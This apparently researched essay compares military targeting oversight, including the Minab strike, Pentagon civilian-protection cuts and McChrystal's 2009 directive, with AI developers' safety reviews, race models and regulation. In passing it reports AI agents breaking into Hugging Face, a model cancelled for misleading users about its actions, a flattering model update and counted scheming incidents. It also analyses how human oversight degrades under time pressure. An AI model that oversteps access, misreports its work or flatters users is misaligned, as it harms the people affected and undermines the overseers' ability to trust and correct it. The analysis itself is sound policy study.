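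The Pentagon says it is complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told the inspector general that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and said the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and the centre to carry out specific tasks. When The Intercept asked about the staff cuts, Hegseth's office said only that it expected to release the centre's report in the summer of 2026.

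Colby's reading shows the weakness of a rule that requires an office to exist, because the Pentagon can satisfy it with nine people as well as with 40. A law requiring the centre to assess every credible report of civilian deaths within 60 days would be harder to satisfy in name only, though the Pentagon might then dispute which reports were credible.

The commanders who were fighting did not push for cuts to the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth offered 11 commands three options, the mildest of which would cut 65 percent of the staff. Nine commands chose the mildest, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make American operations less efficient. The Army's civilian leadership,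 by contrast, wanted to end the programme. Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and the normal targeting process already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

It is unclear whether a full staff would have saved the school in Minab. Former members say they would have updated the no-strike list while the war was being planned, but the wrong entry also went uncorrected in 2023 and 2024, when the programme was growing and had money. The strongest evidence that the cuts did damage comes from after the strikes. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Asked in the Senate about reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, he said his command hadn't looked into them. Five days later he told the House that he and his team had spent the weekend doing so and could link only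 Minab to an American strike. Ten hours of work that weekend would have allowed about 15 minutes per report, and 27 hours about 40 minutes.

Software may make up for some of the missing staff. In an Army exercise, the centre's AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent, but the published accounts don't cover how accurate the faster assessments were. Faster assessments also can't fix the centre's lack of authority. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's staff aren't allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

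In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35 percent of the old total, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One says the commanders supported the proposal. The move would take the centre away from the Army leaders who had asked to close it.

### A restriction that held in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF) in June 2009, and on 2 July he issued a tactical directive, an order about how troops may use force. In it, he told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air strikes on homes and other places where they were likely to kill civilians. Troops could defend themselves, but the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that he ordered commanders to break off a fight if pursuing the Taliban with bombs or artillery would endanger civilians. The order bound all coalition forces (Garamone, 2009, *Directive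 re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*).

*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis for the Joint Staff, found that earlier directives in 2007 and 2008 had failed to prevent large and highly publicised incidents. The numbers improved after McChrystal's order. The figures for deaths below come from the *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009*, by UNAMA, the United Nations mission in the country. The casualty rate comes from ISAF data in Felter and Shapiro's *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017).

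| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths caused by Afghan government and international forces | About 828 in 2008 | 596 in 2009 |
| Civilians killed or wounded by ISAF, per combat incident | About 0.04 | About 0.02 |
| Civilian deaths from all causes in the war | 2,118 in 2008 | 2,412 in 2009 |

The casualty rate is the most useful of these because it adjusts for the increase in fighting that summer. It fell from about four civilians harmed by ISAF per 100 combat incidents to about two.

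The directive can't account for the whole fall. Felter and Shapiro date its start to late May, several weeks before the order. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that aircraft in June 2009 used munitions at about half the rate of the previous June. Commanders were already reacting to a May strike in Farah province that had killed many civilians. The order was part of a broader change that included new training and a staff cell that tracked civilian casualties.

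Three things probably helped the restriction last. The first was that the commander had his own reasons to want it. McChrystal thought he would lose the war if Afghans turned against his troops, and a 2010 study by ISAF advisers found that attacks on coalition forces rose for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians. A general running an air campaign against a distant country may not see civilian deaths harm his own side in this way.

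The restriction also needed very little review. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research that attributes half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. A busy staff may not have time to check identities, but deciding not to bomb a house takes no longer on a day with 50 fights than on a day with five.

ISAF also counted casualties, as well as compliance. If an officer wrongly calls a strike self-defence, the paperwork may look correct, but the casualty count still includes the dead. This happened in September 2009, two months into the new rules, when a strike on two stolen fuel tankers in Kunduz killed dozens of civilians. According to German press accounts of NATO's inquiry, the German colonel who requested the aircraft said his troops were in contact with the enemy when they weren't. Type Investigations (2013) lists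 Kunduz among three strikes in 2008 and 2009 that together may have killed 300 or more civilians.

Soldiers bore some of the risk created by the limits on firepower. An Army Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled building. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon's own weapons couldn't stop the shooting. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. Felter and Shapiro also think the limits protected the Taliban, which probably contributed to the overall rise in civilian deaths. UNAMA attributes 67 percent of the civilian deaths in 2009 to insurgents.

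The effect on soldiers' deaths is less clear. The Joint Staff study found no apparent increase in casualties among friendly forces. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, published in War on the Rocks by Christopher Kolenda, who advised McChrystal and two other ISAF commanders, reports that the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006. That comparison skips the years when the order was new. Kolenda acknowledges a spike around then and attributes it to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. He may be right, but these figures don't rule out that the order led to more troop deaths in its first year.

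Kolenda also reports that ISAF caused 828 civilian deaths in 2008 and 69 percent fewer in 2012. But 828 seems to be the UN's count of deaths caused by Afghan and international forces together, so the 2008 and 2012 figures may not be comparable.

McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, found that some officers had been adding restrictions to the rules. In 2010 he forbade this and stressed the right to self-defence. For air strikes not made in self-defence, he required that no civilians be present. Pressure can evidently make a rule stricter as it passes down the ranks, if officers fear being blamed for a civilian's death more than for losing a fight.

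The limits on air strikes in Afghanistan lasted until the Trump administration chose to relax them in 2017. *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reports that the Costs of War project at Brown University linked this change to a 330 percent rise in civilians killed by such strikes. The US military called the analysis one-sided and said it relied on disputed data.

### What AI developers have promised

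McChrystal's restriction helped his own campaign. An AI developer that delays a model bears most of the losses itself, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Its rivals may also gain from the delay. Developers have therefore made their safety frameworks account for competition.

OpenAI did so in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do this only after confirming that the risk had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

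There is a reasonable case for this exception. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a dangerous task, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. People who want such help will go to the rival. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then prevent much less harm, while still blocking some legitimate users. Without the exception, the company might also abandon its framework altogether or breach it quietly, which would be worse than announcing an exception.

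But if every developer adopts the same clause, each can move down to just above the least careful one. In the example, OpenAI could go from 99 to 60 and still be more protective than its rival. A third company could then cite OpenAI's 60 to justify lowering its own safeguards. Each step might add little risk, but the industry would end up with far weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. The promise to announce any adjustment is the strongest part of the clause, because outsiders could at least see OpenAI use it.

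Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing regardless of what its rivals do. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. According to Time magazine, it would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

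Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Testing had also proved less clear-cut than it had hoped, so a test often could not show whether a model was over a threshold. And a company acting alone probably could not provide some of the security that the old policy would eventually have required, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments.

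The strength of the first reason depends mainly on what a pause would achieve. If rivals carried on, Anthropic would lose influence and the world would gain little, but if a pause by a leading company led governments to act or other companies to follow, it could do a lot of good. Nobody knows which would happen, because no leading developer has paused for long on its own. Changing the promise openly was also more honest than keeping one the company did not expect to honour. Still, the old rule was meant for a situation in which pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it as that situation came closer. Anthropic now mainly has to explain itself after a failed check, which under the old rule would have blocked further training, at least on paper.

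Anthropic has kept another restriction despite serious consequences. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Crootof sees the label as punishment, and argues that private companies shouldn't have to serve as a check on the military because they nearly always have an incentive not to. This restriction was easier to keep than a promise to pause because it concerned a specific use by a specific customer, and both sides could see whether Anthropic had given way.

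The risk reports that replaced the promise to pause had an early test in November 2026. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

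The criticism shows that outside review can catch a weakness in a company's account of itself. But the public cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and if so, the evidence is secret for the same reason it is important.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the statement. Counting expectations is a good design, because a company that waits for proof may have too little time left to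 respond, but it also gives the company more discretion over when to declare the threshold met.

Anthropic made the statement in a filing to sell its shares to the public. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in such a filing, a remedy outsiders don't have when a company revises its own safety policy.

### Stronger rules that are still new

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described rules that would be harder to set aside. It now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ordinary testing may let a model go ahead because nobody has found a serious problem, but a safety case requires somebody to show why it should go ahead. Running out of time before doing so ought to count against the release.

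OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release to the public. A single review before public release would miss the dangers of a model that escapes or misbehaves inside the company. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could time the cutoff, which makes it easier to verify than a promise to be careful.

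Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and not always well. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. Many of the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. A safety case for an AI model could fail the same way if the people preparing it start from the release date and look for evidence to support it.

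OpenAI's new rules had been public for only weeks by early December. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and it had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders have not seen a safety case that its reviewers rejected, and OpenAI still appoints those reviewers and can rewrite the rules. Nobody knows whether the rules would hold if a rival released a much better model while OpenAI's replacement was waiting for approval.

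A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for its budget or its reviewers' careers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

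For a large company, a fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that from an early release might decide to risk the fine. Losing access to the European market would hurt much more, and a restriction could block a model while the company fixed the problem. But the restriction would matter only if the Commission acted quickly, because a model may already have a successor by the time an investigation ends.

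Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after the breaches by their agents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts the companies' internal testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Act covers a model only once it is on sale to the public, and not during the months when its developer is still finding out what it can do. The Commission has also never had to decide whether to take a leading model away from the European businesses that rely on it.

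## The argument from air campaigns to AI developers

Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI's new rules or the European ones will hold when a release is urgent. Any forecast made now has to draw on the experience of organisations that have already reviewed dangerous decisions in a hurry, and several writers have begun to reason this way.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It uses the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza to show how oversight can fail with a person still in place, because the reviewer has to move too fast, can't see the underlying data or works for an institution that rewards speed. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, argues that military AI nominally meets the requirement for human oversight while incentives undermine that oversight.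 *Testing the Limits* (2026), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, connects AI targeting to AI laboratories, where developers largely regulate their own safety testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies have cited an arms race to justify looser safety thresholds for military AI.

These writers mostly discuss military AI or systems already in use. The extension of the comparison to developers' pre-release reviews is original to this section, as are the premises below and the predictions at the end.

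1. When demand for decisions outgrows review capacity and nobody refuses the extra cases, each case gets less review.
2. The loss is greatest where the people who set the pace also control the review.
3. Competition puts this kind of demand on AI developers.
4. Outsiders find it hard to verify a review of a model's alignment, and insiders find it easy to shorten one.

If all four are true, AI developers will tend to keep requiring reviews, and publishing the results, after those reviews can no longer stop a bad release. One company with strong reviews would not refute this, since the claim is about a tendency.

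### Less review for each case

If cases multiply and the staff doesn't, minutes per case must fall, but the amount of checking may not if better tools let reviewers do more in each minute. Suppose software lets a reviewer do in one minute what used to take five. If cases triple, each gets a third of the time but about 1.7 times as much checking, whereas if they rise tenfold, each gets half as much checking as before. So the premise holds only when the number of cases grows faster than the tools improve, and fewer minutes per case don't prove that this has happened.

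The patent study is the best evidence that the loss is real. The warnings about targeting are less clear-cut. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that having less time to decide turns supervision into rubber-stamping, and the Arms Control Association quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Both also blame automation bias, which more time wouldn't necessarily fix.

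A rule that stops each case until somebody clears it protects the review, but the growing queue creates pressure to change the rule. A lot then depends on whether anybody refuses to change it.

### Who controls the review

Some cases don't fit the claim that review suffers most when the people in a hurry control it. General McChrystal set the pace in Afghanistan and also tightened the rules. OpenAI's own managers cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Patent examiners and drug regulators seem to have hurried even though they have no product to sell, but the evidence on drug regulators is disputed.

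Independence is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a sound review. Control over the review matters when the reviewer wants to refuse and the person waiting for approval disagrees. An inventor can't overrule a patent examiner, but the commanders before Minab could dismiss the alerts on their own target files. McChrystal wanted the limits himself, so nobody had to overrule him.

This premise has the weakest support of the four. Nobody has compared independent reviewers with reviewers who answer to the people in a hurry, while keeping the type and pace of review the same. The word "greatest" is a judgement based on a handful of cases, in which the organisations also differed in many other ways.

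### A race between two teams

In a short paper from Oxford, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed mathematically how competition could lead teams to take risks that none of them wants. Their model has *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
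- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, reflects how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when capabilities range from 0 to 10, doing so rarely changes the winner.

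Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Both start at complete safety, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. At complete safety a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so the higher chance of winning is also worth about 0.0067. But the team now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has a reason to cut safety.

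As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At *s* = 0.75, the gain from another small cut is 0.0067 × 0.75, or 0.005, which equals the loss, so both teams stop there. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In general, *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is now 25 percent. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375.

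With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. Each team has only a 20 percent chance of winning if it doesn't cut safety further, so it has less to lose from the extra danger, while cutting safety further improves its chances by as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. Putting μ = 1.5 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

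| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. With two teams at *e* = 1, each sets its safety at half its own capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster if it wins. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3.

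More teams don't always make a race more dangerous. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is skilled enough to be careful.

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or *e* for OpenAI and its rivals. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, because it would mean that a company considers a competitor's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. The last column shows how much the result depends on this assumption. But the model does establish that teams can end up taking large risks without being reckless or mistaken about the danger.

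### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so a weaker team sometimes wins. Public information is then safer than private information, except when small leads decide the race. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close.

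*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More hopefully, a firm in the model that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. This weakens Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause, provided rivals would have believed the promise.

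In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing is the only outcome that can last when this risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, either can last.

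The risk of disaster may have to be high before self-interest leads both firms to slow down. Suppose that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, that safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, and that the risk of racing is constant. Slowing to the pace of safety research would lower their profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year, so both would do better by slowing down only if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10 percent a year. The public would surely find that level of danger intolerable, but the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

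Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The earlier finding that knowledge is dangerous differs because it comes from a model in which each team chooses only once, so a team can use knowledge only to judge how far to cut safety. Firms that can respond over time can also use it to see that a rival has slowed down.

The two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), had reached a similar result two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin*, for firms that can stop but never restart. In their model, if news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. They quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone did. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.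 A review that outsiders can't verify makes enforcement harder, since it gives a rival no evidence that anyone has slowed down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a familiar result that competing labs underinvest in safety. It tries to measure the parts of that underinvestment, including the harm that a lab's hazard does to others and the contest for the prize itself.

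*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides a little evidence on how people behave. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would make people more careful. When they looked for other patterns, they found that an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent in their fullest analyses, and that players who had fallen behind took more risks.

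This result fits the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but the researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment. Everyone in the experiment was also competing, so it can't show how the same people would have behaved without a rival.

### Whether developers have to race

Some writers deny that racing is the rational choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases several risks, offers less than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that lags behind a moderately hostile rival holds back a risky technology until it has caught up.

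These arguments are mainly about states. They may well be right, and they show that restraint could serve the people who are racing. The argument about reviews depends only on whether companies are racing, wisely or not, and their behaviour supports the view that they are. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the frontier so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Company leaders would have less need to ask for help if they could easily slow down on their own. They may have other motives, though, and Fudenberg and Koh quote critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents.

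A better objection is that competition can reward safety. The Civitas Institute, a research centre in Texas, argues that a competitive market can favour aligned AI if buyers understand the risks of each product. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that view, because a model that misleads its users about what it has done is a worse product. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that competition drives alignment down to the lowest level developers can get away with, but only if work on alignment slows the growth of capabilities. Where that work makes a model more reliable for customers, competition could encourage it instead.

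However, some failures harm people other than the customer. The people harmed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face weren't necessarily using those agents. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that how AI companies make money may raise or lower their customers' demand for safety. So competition probably protects tests for faults that annoy the buyer, and puts the most pressure on tests for rare faults that would mostly hurt someone else.

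### Checking an alignment review from outside

In one respect, outsiders can check a released AI model far more easily than a target, because anybody can question the model thousands of times but nobody outside the military can rerun a strike. Bollinger and colleagues describe how researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had posted online. They found 698 credible incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many as the first, though some of that increase may reflect heavier use or more posting.

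This kind of work tests the model only after its release, and outsiders can learn little from it about the review. If a released model deceives someone, they can't tell whether the reviewers lacked time, used a poor test, or found the fault and accepted it. And nobody posts conversations with a model that only the developer's staff can use.

Alignment testing is easy to shorten because it has no natural end. A team that looks for deception for three days instead of 30 has still tested for deception and can write a report with the same headings, whereas an engineer who inspects half of a bridge leaves an obvious half undone. METR's inconclusive results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even careful testers may be unable to settle a question about a model. A manager can then sincerely argue that another week of testing wouldn't settle it either.

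Companies could make their reviews easier to verify by publishing how many hours people spent on each part or by letting an outside auditor watch. The premise describes the usual arrangement in 2026, which a regulator could change.

### Where the comparison with air strikes is weak

Volume is the most obvious difference. A developer makes a few release decisions a year, while an air force may approve a thousand targets in a day. If 50 testers spend 20 eight-hour days on a model, they put 8,000 hours into one decision, far more than 20 seconds per target.

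Reviewers of AI tests can also have too little time to check everything. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the coding tasks that OpenAI simulated to test GPT-6 Astra would need 9,000 hours. The lesson about volume therefore applies to test records and to the actions of AI agents, but much less to the decision to release a model. That decision is more like the Challenger launch or the choice of the building in Belgrade as a target, where senior people had time for meetings and still didn't ask the question that mattered. For releases, the argument has to be based on deadlines and on who can overrule the testers.

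War is also an emergency, and delay can kill people. An AI company that skips a test can't usually claim that kind of emergency, so its waivers should be harder to defend. But civilian organisations have let their safety checks slip without one. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares human approval of AI strikes with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 whose better automation made it faster and easier to use. Leveson and Turner, who investigated its accidents in 1993, described operators who saw error messages so often that they routinely pressed a key to carry on. The machine gave massive overdoses to six known patients, and several died.

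Some wartime excuses are starting to appear in commerce too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, writes that many policymakers now want to remove safeguards because they fear a rival power will dominate AI. Wars also tend to have quiet periods in which a staff can rebuild its target bank, but it is hard to see when competing AI companies would get such a break.

A developer, unlike a distant air force, bears some of the harm from its mistakes. How much this encourages caution depends on how the harm is shared. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster harms everyone. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci assume that a firm bears part of the damage.

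They find that a company without competitors chooses the right release date for society only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. Suppose a bad release would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, while a good one would bring it $1 billion in profit and its customers $3 billion in value. The company bears a tenth of the harm but earns a quarter of the benefit, so it is too eager to release. When two companies compete, the advantage of being first can lead both to release too early even if the shares match, and this is more likely when their models are similar.

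Choi and colleagues also examine a difference that favours developers, since a company can withdraw a model but nobody can recall a missile that has landed. In their model, a withdrawn product does no further harm, and its release shows everyone whether it was safe. If testing is imprecise, firms may release too late because each waits for the other to go first. So an early release after a short test isn't always a mistake. This defence holds for a flattering chatbot that OpenAI can replace in three days, but not for stolen data or a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

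Regulators and reporters also watch developers. The press learned of OpenAI's hurried GPT-4o tests within two months, and it has quickly reported departures and cancelled releases. But reporters covered the wars too, and they learned of the Minab missile strike after it happened. Outsiders can see dates and accidents much more easily than how thorough a review was, so their attention may do more to keep the paperwork in order than to improve the checking.

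The strongest objection is that the military cases were selected for failure. The embassy in Belgrade, the school in Minab and Talon Anvil are well known because something went wrong. Studying only crashed aircraft would similarly make flying look far more dangerous than it is. The rest of the Kosovo campaign was also rushed, but it gets left out of such lists because the Pentagon knew of no other target that planners had misidentified.

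These cases can therefore show how a check fails under pressure, but not how often. Estimating that requires studies that didn't select their cases by outcome, and the only strong one in this report is about patents. The argument from air campaigns to AI developers is therefore weaker than it seems after reading the accounts of Gaza and Minab.

### Predictions that could prove false

Several things that the argument predicts have already happened at least once, so only events from 2027 onwards can test it.

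If the argument applies to AI developers, required reviews should stay in their safety frameworks while the time people spend on them falls. The argument would be weaker if developers published reviewer hours for each major release and the hours held steady as releases sped up. It would also be weaker if companies openly removed requirements they could no longer meet, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. Hours could also fall because tests improved. In that case, users and outside researchers should find fewer serious faults in each new model, after allowing for how many people use it.

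The argument predicts that companies will move the threshold for extra safeguards when a model comes close to it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes a similar complaint about military AI. Companies have good reasons to revise their thresholds, so when and in which direction they change them matters more than whether they do. Loosening a threshold after seeing a model's first scores fits the prediction, but setting it beforehand and then obeying it does not. The record in 2026 was mixed. When their models neared a threshold, Anthropic turned to a staff survey for Opus 4.6, while OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra.

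If the argument is right, warnings that used to stop work will come to be treated as advice. At OpenAI, staff would start to clear serious alerts without understanding them. The company could test this by planting alerts it knows to be genuine. If staff kept catching the same share of them as the number of alerts grew, the prediction would be wrong. Another cancellation like that of GPT-6.1 Astra would be even stronger evidence against it if the company had no good model to sell instead.

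Automated checks are already replacing human ones, which may be an improvement. The worry is that people will also stop checking the automated checks. A developer could show that this hasn't happened by having people review a random sample of the cases the software passed, and publishing with every release the share that should not have passed. Without this review, the company can learn very little from a low number of reported faults.

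Finally, if the argument holds, we should expect companies to take longer to explain incidents than to release their next models. If a developer releases a model every month and needs four months to publish the causes of a breach, it will have released about four more models before anyone outside can ask whether it fixed those causes. The prediction is wrong if developers regularly publish a full account before the next major release, or hold the release until they have one. OpenAI soon explained what had gone wrong with the update that made its model flatter users, so a fast review is possible when the fault is embarrassing but harmless enough to discuss. The harder test will be an incident where an explanation would expose the company to lawsuits or help its rivals.
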